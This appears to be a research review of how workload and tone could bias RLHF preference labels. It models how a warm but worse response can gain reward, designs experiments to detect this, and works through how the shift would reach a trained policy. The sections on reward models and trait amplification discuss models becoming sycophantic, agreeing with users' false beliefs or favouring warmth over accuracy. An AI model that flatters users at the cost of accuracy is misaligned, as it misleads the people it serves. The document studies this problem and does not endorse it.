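In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's work. Participants extracted carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports, with a suggested figure for each of ten items. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

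People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was each person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation.

People in this study could avoid the extra work by accepting the suggestion, whereas a time limit rushes annotators whichever response they choose. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may simply read more carefully. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more on an AI system's suggestions when they had less time to decide. That research is closer to the effect at issue, but it concerns suggested answers rather than a model's manner.

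A time limit can also be too mild to reveal an effect of workload. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026), people answered easy and difficult questions with and without a timer. The timer cut the average response time on difficult questions from 17.1 to 12.0 seconds, but accuracy stayed about the same. If an annotation experiment used a similarly mild limit, researchers might find no effect and wrongly conclude that workload is harmless. They should record how long each comparison takes and how rushed annotators feel, and include some pairs with a known error to check whether the limit makes errors harder to find.

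### Crossing tone with quality

To separate tone from quality, the researcher writes four responses to each prompt: warm and correct, plain and correct, warm and wrong, and plain and wrong. For the question about the £60 coat, the correct responses give £51 and the wrong ones give £45. The warm ones add a friendly sentence with no factual claim. Even a rushed annotator can do this sum, so most items would need errors that take about a minute to find.

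A computer then randomly assigns each annotator to a normal or a high workload. Time pressure, fatigue and cognitive load each need their own high-workload group. If the same people were hurried, tired and distracted, a collector who found an effect wouldn't know whether to change the quotas or the shifts. One group could have half the median time from a pilot, another could do two hours of other labelling first, and a third could keep an eight-digit number in mind while they label. All the groups should earn the same hourly pay and know that slow or wrong answers won't cost them money.

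The instructions should ask annotators to judge only accuracy, so that any preference for warmth is an error. Annotators should have to choose a response, because otherwise they could correctly call two equally accurate responses a tie, which would reveal nothing about the influence of tone. Hiding model names and starting a new conversation for each pair would limit the test to impressions from the text on the screen. To study impressions that build up over time, the researcher could run the carryover test under both workloads and check whether the warm first answer affects busy annotators more.

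The table applies the two-weight model to three kinds of response pair. As before, *a* is the weight on quality, *b* is the weight on character, and any difference in quality or character between the two responses is one unit.

| Annotator's state | a | b | Warmer of two equally good responses wins | Better of two equally warm responses wins | Warmer, worse response beats plainer, better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
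| Normal workload | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 73.1% | 35.4% |
| Noisier choices | 0.5 | 0.2 | 55.0% | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| Less attention to quality | 0.5 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 62.2% | 47.5% |
| More reliance on character | 1 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Both of the last two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 62.2% | 52.5% |

High workload could make annotators' choices noisier, reduce their attention to quality, or increase their reliance on character. Any of these would make a warmer but worse response win more often, so pairs of equally good responses are needed to help tell them apart. The warmer response wins about 60% of these equal-quality pairs under normal workload. Under high workload, that falls to 55% if choices only become noisier, stays at 60% if annotators only pay less attention to quality, and rises to 65% if they rely more heavily on character.

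Workload may therefore have had an effect even if the equally good pairs stay at 60% under high workload. The equally warm pairs would show whether the weight on quality had fallen. The researcher can recover both weights by converting win rates to log-odds. A win rate of 64.6% gives a *b* of 0.6, and 62.2% gives an *a* of 0.5. Extra noise and extra reliance on character could also cancel out and leave the equally good pairs at 60%. The researcher can't use the model to distinguish that combination from a simple loss of attention to quality, but both would produce the same labels.

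The two responses in each pair meant to be equally good must actually match in quality. Suppose the friendly rewrite made a response slightly vaguer, and so worse by 0.2 units. The warm version would then win 55.0% of the time under normal workload and 57.4% once the weight on quality halved, and the researcher might attribute the rise to character. To guard against this, the researcher can write the plain version first for half the prompts and the warm version first for the rest, and can have people with plenty of time compare the factual claims with the tone removed.

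Annotators in the high-workload groups may be more likely to quit, and those who remain may be faster readers. The researcher should report how many annotators left each group. The researcher should also count expired items separately, because annotators will run out of time more often on long or difficult pairs.

### How many labels the experiment needs

The difference between 59.9% and 64.6% is small enough that chance could easily hide it. A standard formula gives the number of independent labels that each group needs:

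$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With the unrounded rates of 0.5987 and 0.6457, n is about 1,670. Rounding them to 60% and 65% would lower n to about 1,470, because it widens the difference from 4.7 to 5 percentage points and the formula divides by the square of that difference.

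Labels from one annotator aren't independent, since someone who likes warmth will choose the warm response again and again. The design effect measures how many times more labels the study needs as a result:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The number of labels per annotator is m, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. With 50 labels each and a correlation of 0.02, D is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Each group then needs about 3,300 labels on equally good pairs, from 67 annotators. At $15 an hour and ten comparisons an hour, each comparison would cost $1.50 and two groups would cost about $9,900.

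| Labels per annotator | Needed per group if ρ = 0.02 | Needed per group if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,970 labels from 197 people | 3,170 labels from 318 people |
| 50 | 3,300 labels from 67 people | 9,850 labels from 197 people |
| 200 | 8,310 labels from 42 people | 34,900 labels from 175 people |

Nobody seems to have measured the within-annotator correlation for tone's effect on preference labels, so a pilot should estimate it. Beck and colleagues planned their study with a design effect of 1.25, based on earlier annotations of similar tables. If they assumed ten items per person, that figure implies a correlation of about 0.03. The correlation could be higher for tone, since people may well differ more in their taste in tone than in their skill at reading tables.

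Extra labels from the same few people soon add little information. If labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.02, five annotators can never provide as much information as 250 independent labels, however many they produce. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined less over long sessions with a new label format than with ordinary comparisons. This result calls for caution because each format had only five annotators, so the difference could come from differences between the annotators. The study also compared formats, not workloads.

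Annotators who share an office or a manager may resemble one another too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to clusters of 200 workers, with a correlation of 0.1 and one label per worker. The design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 workers provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative, but they give a good reason to assign workloads at random within each team. If one team had a high workload and another a normal one, any difference between the teams could be mistaken for an effect of workload.

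Another design needs fewer annotators because each one works under both conditions, in random order. An annotator's consistent liking for warmth then affects both sets of labels and mostly cancels out when they are compared. This design suits time pressure, which the researcher can add or remove between blocks. Fatigue takes longer to wear off, so the fresh and tired sessions would have to take place on different days.

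Pairs in which the warmer response is worse need far fewer labels than pairs in which the two responses are equally good. Detecting a rise from 35.4% to 47.5% takes only about 260 independent labels per group. A collector with little money could use these pairs first to test whether workload changes the labels, then pay for labels on the equally good pairs if it does.

### Repeated items and drift in existing records

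Someone auditing an old dataset can't assign workloads, but timestamps may show which labels annotators gave early in a session and which they gave late. The best evidence comes from pairs that the same person judged twice, because the responses were the same both times.

Annotators change their minds even when their workload hasn't obviously changed. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This makes sense for getting reliable labels, but an auditor interested in character should keep the slight preferences, because tone probably has the most influence when the responses are otherwise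 close.

The direction in which labels change late in a session is more informative than a drop in agreement, which could just mean that tired annotators choose more randomly. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs once early and once late, and change their choice on 30. If 20 changes favour the warmer response and 10 favour the plainer one, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 10% of the time. For a split of 21 to 9, the probability is about 4%. Half the pairs should appear for the first time late in one session and return early in the next, so that the effect of seeing a pair again isn't confused with the effect of being tired.

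The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* each judged 80 hidden repeats and gave the same label as before on 61 and 67 of them. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the other changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Neither imbalance was statistically significant, but with so few changes the test could have detected only an extreme one. The annotator with two such changes used "annoying" more often in the second batch of items, so that person's standards may still have changed. These labels also concerned a rhetorical device, not preferences between responses.

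If no items were labelled twice, an auditor can still check how labels change over a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at people who sorted images into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, which hid large changes in some individuals. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, despite passing eight of ten attention checks. The researchers picked these two because their accuracy drifted, so they aren't typical, but they show why an auditor should plot each annotator's labels separately and not rely on attention checks alone.

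Images have correct categories, so accuracy there is easy to follow. For preference labels, an auditor would need fact-checkers to score quality and unhurried people to score tone. They could then let both weights change with h, the hours since the session began:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (a + a'h)(Q_A-Q_B) + (b + b'h)(C_A-C_B)$$

If annotators relied more on character under workload, b′ would be positive, and if they paid less attention to quality, a′ would be negative. If they only became noisier, both weights would shrink in the same proportion.

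Long runs of identical choices are a cruder sign of trouble. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted runs of at least five identical sentiment labels and found that they became more common for two of their three annotators from the fifth batch on, when agreement was also falling fastest. In comparisons where responses are randomly assigned to sides, one run in 16 would be at least five choices long by chance. A higher share suggests that the annotator is choosing by position, which is a different problem from favouring a likeable model.

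### Completion times and changes in the task

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports how long seven people took to compare pairs of stories and rate them on six qualities. Each person judged 60 pairs, and each story was about 450 words long. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish both stories in 108 seconds, someone would have to read about 500 words a minute, which would leave no time for rating.

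The researchers kept one unusually fast annotator, who was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. Removing this person shifted the overall result about as much as removing some of the much slower annotators did. Recalculating the result without each annotator in turn is better than excluding everyone who finishes in less than a fixed time. But a steady pace doesn't rule out fatigue, because a tired person can take just as long and absorb less.

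The task often changes along with time of day and hours worked. Harder prompts may arrive in the afternoon, or a new model may enter the comparison halfway through a project. Suppose the weights on quality and character stay at 1 and 0.4, but the models improve and the usual gap in quality shrinks from 1 unit to 0.2. The win rate of the warmer, worse response would rise from 35.4% to 55.0%, even though annotators relied on character as much as before.

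An auditor should therefore compare labels from the same person on similar prompts, with the same models and version of the instructions. People who find the work tiring may leave early, so the labels from the fourth hour would come only from those who could tolerate it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it as evidence against their hypothesis if drift disappeared once an auditor accounted for changes in annotators, prompts, models and instructions. They would count it as evidence for the hypothesis if drift persisted and followed annotators' exposure to distressing material, though this would not prove it, because nobody assigned the conditions at random.

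### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't express a stable preference. In PRISM, they looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated more than once and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%). A robustness check in the same paper gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how often PRISM annotators contradicted themselves, because the denominators are so different.

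Many of the 136 gaps may also have been reasonable, because people can fairly give different scores to different responses. The prompts were identical in 135 of the cases, but the responses were identical in only 65. Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points.

The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases (57%) the annotator had no real preference. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases (32%), they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

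Impressions of character may explain the Kanye West example, since the same text could seem "balanced" or "evasive", but this is a guess because nobody recorded what the annotator thought of the model. Earlier turns could also account for some of the gaps. A polite reply to a thank-you may deserve the same score every time, but an annotator who has just had a frustrating conversation might mark it down. The lower score would then reflect carryover from the earlier turns rather than the absence of a preference.

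Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent. The 57% is a share of large disagreements, so it doesn't show how many PRISM labels, or other preference labels, are empty. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate base rates from these cases and that other people might classify some of them differently. They also didn't measure workload. They write that time pressure encourages snap judgements, and they advise collectors to set realistic limits and review unusually fast labels, but they present no data on the effects of time pressure.

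Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, which is a different task from preference labelling. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators can therefore differ from the rest in a consistent direction, so removing them may change the average opinion as well as reduce noise. The researchers found no annotator characteristics that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen people in advance. Working conditions may therefore matter, but this finding doesn't show that they do.

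For new datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two copies and preferably in another session. They suggest 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. But if someone agrees with themselves 70% of the time, 20 repeats would estimate that rate only to within about 20 percentage points. This is enough to identify people who answer almost at random, but to study workload, a collector would have to pool repeats from many annotators and plan which copies appear early and late.

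### The rater-state audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have the most developed proposal for linking annotators' working conditions to trained models. They define a "rater state shift" as a sustained, systematic change in an annotator's mood, attention or self-control caused by working conditions. The shift becomes a "rater state confound" when it affects the recorded label, which then no longer reflects a stable judgement of the responses. When this happens to many annotators at once, they call it "correlated rater state bias".

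Their hypothesis concerns distress more than hurry. They suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to favour responses that comfort the user immediately, validate them without conditions and take a long time to get to advice. They make five predictions:

1. The longer annotators' total exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
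2. An affected model shows this style most strongly in answers about trauma and loneliness, and least in answers to neutral questions.
3. Models trained on labels from different annotators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are distressed, affected models offer more validation relative to redirection, such as coping strategies or sources of help.
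5. When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support and give fewer standard refusals.

Only the first prediction concerns the labels. Testing it requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies keep private. Even with those records, an auditor would have to separate the effect of exposure from changes in the tasks. Strained annotators might tire of effusive answers and start to prefer blunt ones, which would count against the prediction.

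The other four concern what models write, so outsiders can look for the pattern. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses to each prompt from every model. One measure counts the validating and redirecting sentences in a response, adds one to each count, and divides the first by the second. A response with three validating sentences and one that suggests a helpline would score (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2. Other measures include how early the first validation comes and how often the model hedges.

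We couldn't tell from a high score why the model writes that way. The company may have wanted a comforting assistant, or the style may come from the system prompt or other training data. The planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, and tests only whether the measures work. It couldn't detect the effect of tired annotators, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in that model's preference training.

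Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference annotators undergo such a change, or that it has reached any model's training data. Most of the evidence for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Their calculation of how a shift in labels could spread through training starts from assumed values. They propose controlled studies that compare annotators under neutral and stressful conditions, and say these would need ethical review because the material could retraumatise people. An experiment on time limits would be less risky, though it still shouldn't put anyone's pay at risk.

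### What annotators' explanations can reveal

Asking annotators why they preferred a response would be much cheaper. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well such explanations track people's choices. It used a method called choice blindness, in which a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice and asks them to justify it. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. After ten of the choices, annotators saw one response on a new page, were told they had chosen it as the better one, and were asked why. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

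Annotators pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). In one case, a participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the "morning star". The page then displayed the other response, which confused Lucifer with the planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% makes annotators' explanations look less connected to their choices than they were. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reason matched the response the annotator originally chose, so the annotator seems to have remembered something about it. Another 71 reasons (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either response. Only 42 (21%) clearly drew on the swapped response. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with a manual check afterwards.

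Some people may have noticed a swap without mentioning it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Participants could see only one response when they wrote their reasons, whereas many professional annotators can see both throughout. Wu didn't vary workload or the model's tone. The swaps came after the choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were bad.

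A fluent reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice. When annotators didn't object to a swapped response, their explanations were no different in length or timing from those they gave for real choices. A reviewer who read "more accurate" beside a label couldn't tell whether the annotator had checked the facts or had liked the tone and looked for a respectable reason afterwards. Vague reasons may be a little more useful, since a sudden increase in them late in a shift could suggest that annotators have stopped reading closely.

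Wu recommends trying procedures that make annotators state their criteria before they choose. An annotator might first have to mark the claim they checked and say whether it was true. This wouldn't remove the influence of tone, but a reviewer could verify the answer. In the factorial experiment, the researcher wouldn't need to rely on annotators' explanations to detect the effect of tone. If warm wording alone raises a response's win rate, and raises it further among annotators randomly given less time, then tone affected the labels even if every annotator sincerely reported judging only the facts.

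## Calculating how a shift in labels changes the reward model and the trained model

If an experiment showed that a heavy workload makes annotators choose warm but worse responses more often, someone collecting labels would want to know how much of that change reaches the trained model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a short chain of algebraic equations for calculating this. The numbers below use the invented weights of the two-weight model, so they show only how large the effect would be if every step worked as assumed.

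### From the labels to the reward gap

Take one pair, a warmer, worse response and a plainer, better one. Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator with a normal workload chooses the warmer one, and δ the amount that a heavy workload adds to it. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators with a heavy workload, the average probability is:

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

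In the two-weight model, a heavy workload raises the probability from 35.4% to 52.5%, so δ is 17.1 percentage points. If one label in five comes from a busy annotator, the average rises by 3.4 points to 38.8%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. If the reward model fits the average exactly, its gap changes by:

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

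Here the gap goes from −0.600 to −0.454, so Δr is about 0.15. The better response still scores higher, but its lead is about a quarter smaller.

An increase of the same number of percentage points changes the reward gap more when one response rarely wins. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a win rate rising from 50% to 53%, which changes the gap by 0.12. A rise from 5% to 8% would change it by 0.50.

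Repeating the calculation for other pairs shows that a reward model trained on the mixture behaves like an annotator who gives quality a weight of about 0.89 and character about 0.44, compared with 1 and 0.4 for an unhurried annotator.

### From the reward gap to the policy

Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise:

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

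The policy is π, the starting model is π_ref, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when they give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. The strength of the penalty is λ. The policy that does best on this objective is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

The trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x is proportional to the starting model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward r. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites work by Korbak and colleagues that treats this as a Bayesian update, where the starting model is the prior and λ controls how strongly the reward changes that prior.

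Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The change in the labels therefore multiplies the odds of the warmer response against the plainer one by:

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

With Δr = 0.146 and λ = 0.1, this is e^1.46, or about 4.3.

The increase is small in absolute terms because the warmer response starts from a very low base. Suppose the starting model writes only these two responses, with equal probability. With only unhurried labels, the ideal policy would write the warmer, worse one 0.25% of the time, because dividing the gap of −0.6 by 0.1 gives log-odds of −6. If one label in five came from a busy annotator, that share would rise to 1.1%. The warmer response would score higher only if more than 85% of the labels came from busy annotators.

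The share of warmer, worse responses changes much more for closer pairs. If the warmer response is worse by only 0.45 units, the reward gap goes from −0.05 to +0.03. The odds rise only 2.3 times, but that share goes from 38% to 58%. The increase in odds is therefore a poor guide to what users would notice, and most of the harm would come from pairs that careful annotators find almost equal.

### What the strength of the penalty means

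The table repeats the original case with different values of f and λ.

| Labels from busy annotators | Average choice of the warmer, worse response | Change in reward gap | Odds multiplied by, if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.2 | If λ = 0.1 | If λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.3% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 37.1% | 0.07 | 1.08 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 38.8% | 0.15 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 18.6 |
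| 50% | 44.0% | 0.36 | 1.43 | 6.0 | 35.7 | 1,270 |

At λ = 1, if both responses start out equally likely, the ideal policy writes the warmer one as often as annotators chose it, which is 38.8% of the time when one label in five is busy. A lower λ makes the policy's preference stronger than the annotators', and a higher λ makes it weaker.

This holds only when rewards are on the log-odds scale. If a developer multiplied every score by ten, λ = 1 would do what λ = 0.1 did before. Readers can't tell whether λ = 0.1 is a strong penalty without knowing how spread out the rewards were.

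Published values of λ also vary. *SuperHF* (2023) tried values from 0 to 0.4 and got the highest reward at 0.2. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. With a fixed target, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the optimum, because doubling every score doubles the λ needed to hit the target.

### Random errors and shared shifts

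In a large dataset, errors cancel out if they are independent and average to zero, as when annotators lean towards warmth on some items and away from it on others for unrelated reasons. With 100 independent labels on pairs like the one above, chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points, which could hide the 3.4-point shift from workload. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by about half a point, but the shift from workload is still 3.4 points.

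A shift can persist even if annotators don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that fδ is the same whether busy annotators err independently or in clusters, although clustering makes fδ harder to measure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how well large datasets deal with independent noise. In their model, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most:

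$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit is the same whether labels are noiseless or have independent Bradley-Terry noise, and in both cases a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of it. The researchers tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. It fitted well with and without added noise.

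Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of M, so with more comparisons a developer can safely let the policy move further from where it started. This is sensible if the labels centre on what the developer wants. But if the labels share a shift, a developer who follows this advice would loosen the constraint as the dataset grows, and the policy would move further in the direction of the shift.

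Preference data may already contain one shared bias of this kind. Annotators tend to favour text to which base models assign high probability, even among equally correct responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this bias can persist even when the reward is estimated perfectly, and that adding preference data doesn't remove it. The bias is unrelated to workload, but the same calculation applies.

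Some random errors don't average to zero. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates annotators who sometimes give an arbitrary label, perhaps because they are tired. Such labels pull the win rate towards 50%, and more data wouldn't remove this pull. If a fifth of the labels in the worked case were coin flips, the warmer, worse response would win 38.3% of the time, almost as often as in the workload case, and the odds at λ = 0.1 would rise by a factor of 3.5.

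The two cases again differ on pairs of equally good responses. Coin flips would reduce the warmer response's advantage in reward from 0.40 to 0.32, whereas the workload shift would raise it to 0.44. Coin flips shrink every gap in reward towards zero, which has a similar effect to training with a stronger penalty.

### When a favoured trait grows during training

The calculation so far compares two trained policies, one trained on labels from busy annotators and one not. It doesn't show whether a trait becomes more common than it was before training. In the worked case, the warmer, worse response fell from 50% of the model's output before training to 1.1% after, even with the busy annotators' labels.

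Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for growth. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any trait. Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Their paper measures optimisation pressure with β, which is 1/λ here. For the ideal policy:

$$\text{change in the trait's frequency} = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\ e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

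The covariance, taken over responses from the starting model, is positive if responses with the trait have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than responses without it. Training can therefore make a trait more common only if the starting model already produces it and the reward model tends to score it highly.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change can also be written as:

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0'\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

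Here p₁ and p₀′ are the starting shares of responses with and without the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/λ) in each group. When the penalty is strong, the trait grows if responses with it get a higher average reward than those without it.

A made-up example shows how workload could change whether training makes warm answers more or less common. Suppose the starting model's warm answers are correct 35% of the time and its plain ones 80% of the time, and a correct answer is worth one unit of quality. With the unhurried weights, warm answers have an average reward of 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75 and plain ones 0.80, so training with a strong penalty makes warm answers slightly rarer. With the weights from the mixture, the averages are about 0.75 for warm answers and 0.71 for plain ones, so warm answers become more common.

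With a weak penalty, the averages no longer determine the outcome, because e^(r/λ) gives far more weight to the highest rewards. At λ = 0.1, if half the starting model's answers were warm, the ideal policy would be warm about 96% of the time with labels from unhurried annotators alone. This is because the highest-scoring answers are both warm and correct, and the policy would write almost nothing else. Labels from busy annotators would raise the warm share only to 97%. A rise in warmth after training therefore doesn't prove harm or a workload effect. The danger is greatest on prompts where the model can't easily be both warm and correct.

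Shapira and colleagues also relate the average reward to the labels. They take every pairing of a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, convert the agreeing response's chance of being preferred to log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

A simple win rate can be misleading about which kind of response gets the higher average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so it gets a lower average reward than correction. An auditor who only counted wins for warm responses could make the same mistake.

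The researchers tested the idea on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less common on the others, as the theory predicted.

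This supports the link from reward to behaviour, but the researchers didn't study workload. They also used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, and acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured the agreeing answers partly for their encouraging style. Researchers studying impressions of character would want to measure any effect of that style.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers also depends only on the order of their scores. In the worked case, the plainer response still scores higher after the shift, so this method would still pick it. In the closer pair, the gap changed sign, so the method would switch to the warmer response.

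### How well the assumptions hold

An exact fit is the easiest assumption to defend for the averaging step. A mixture of labels from busy and unhurried annotators doesn't strictly follow the Bradley-Terry rule even if each group's labels do, but for the one-unit differences used here, the mismatch in the reward gap is less than 0.001. It would be larger if workload changed the weights more.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry learning combines labels from different hidden conditions by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this result describes the limit of infinite comparisons and a fully expressive reward model. A warm response's rank can therefore depend on which responses it was compared with, as well as on how busy the annotators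 were.

Real reward models also make errors, which could hide a small shift. According to a guarantee from Shapira and colleagues, if every choice probability lies between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.15 in average log-odds is certain to produce a positive reward gap only if the model's average error on those pairs is below about 1.35 percentage points. That threshold covers the worst case, and errors unrelated to tone would be much less likely to hide the shift. Errors can also exaggerate a shift, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard training magnifies subtle artefacts in the data.

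Using one pair to represent many is a bigger simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a reward model has to infer "a scalar explanation" from many comparisons. Suppose workload shifts the labels on only a quarter of prompts, and the reward model can't tell which ones. It would learn a bonus for warmth of roughly 0.04, and the odds at λ = 0.1 would rise about 1.4 times on every prompt. The effect would be weaker where the labels had shifted, but it would also appear on prompts that annotators had judged normally.

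The least realistic assumption is that training reaches the ideal optimum. With the penalty of 0.001 that Anthropic used in 2022, and rewards on the log-odds scale, the formula would multiply the odds by a number with 64 digits. No training run gets near that. Shapira and colleagues say that standard algorithms approximate the ideal policy only when they run close to convergence and the model is flexible enough. Lower penalties can also make training unstable, and *SuperHF* gives this as the reason for its poor rewards at the weakest penalties.

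Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum. If they stopped when the log-odds had moved halfway, the multiplier in the worked case would be about 2.1 instead of 4.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty behaved much like early stopping. For a given distance from the starting model, the policy's true score was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings. If that holds more widely, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves without steering it away from the biased part of the reward. A stronger penalty would reduce the unwanted warmth, but also the gains in quality.

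Models usually go through several rounds of training. If a developer started a second round from the trained policy and the labels shifted by the same amount, the ideal odds would multiply again, to about 18.6 times their original value. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect that later stages may use different annotators or several reward models, which may dilute or override the effect.

### What would make the effect vanish

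The effect vanishes if δ is zero, meaning that workload doesn't change which response annotators choose. It could also average out if busy annotators favoured warm responses on half the prompts and plain ones on the other half. If nothing in the text distinguished the two halves, the reward model would have no consistent shift in tone preference to learn. If the halves were recognisable, say because one contained personal problems and the other coding questions, the reward model could learn both shifts.

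The reward model can only learn from features it can detect. An annotator may form an impression over several conversations that leaves no trace in the response being labelled. If that impression moves labels in ways that tone, length and wording don't predict, it acts as noise in the labels. If the shift does follow the text, the reward model could learn it even without workload records, but the missing records would make the shift hard to undo. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal hidden types of annotator. Someone with only the choices probably couldn't tell which ones came from busy annotators either.

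The effect also disappears when the starting model's responses never vary in the trait. In the formula for a yes-or-no trait, the product p₁p₀′ is 0.25 when half the responses have the trait and about 0.01 when 1% do. If a model almost always gives the correct price of a discounted coat, a reward that slightly favours a friendly wrong answer will change its answers very little. The same reward could have a much larger effect on questions where the model is unsure, which are often the ones a hurried annotator can't check.

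## Checking reward models and trained models for the effect

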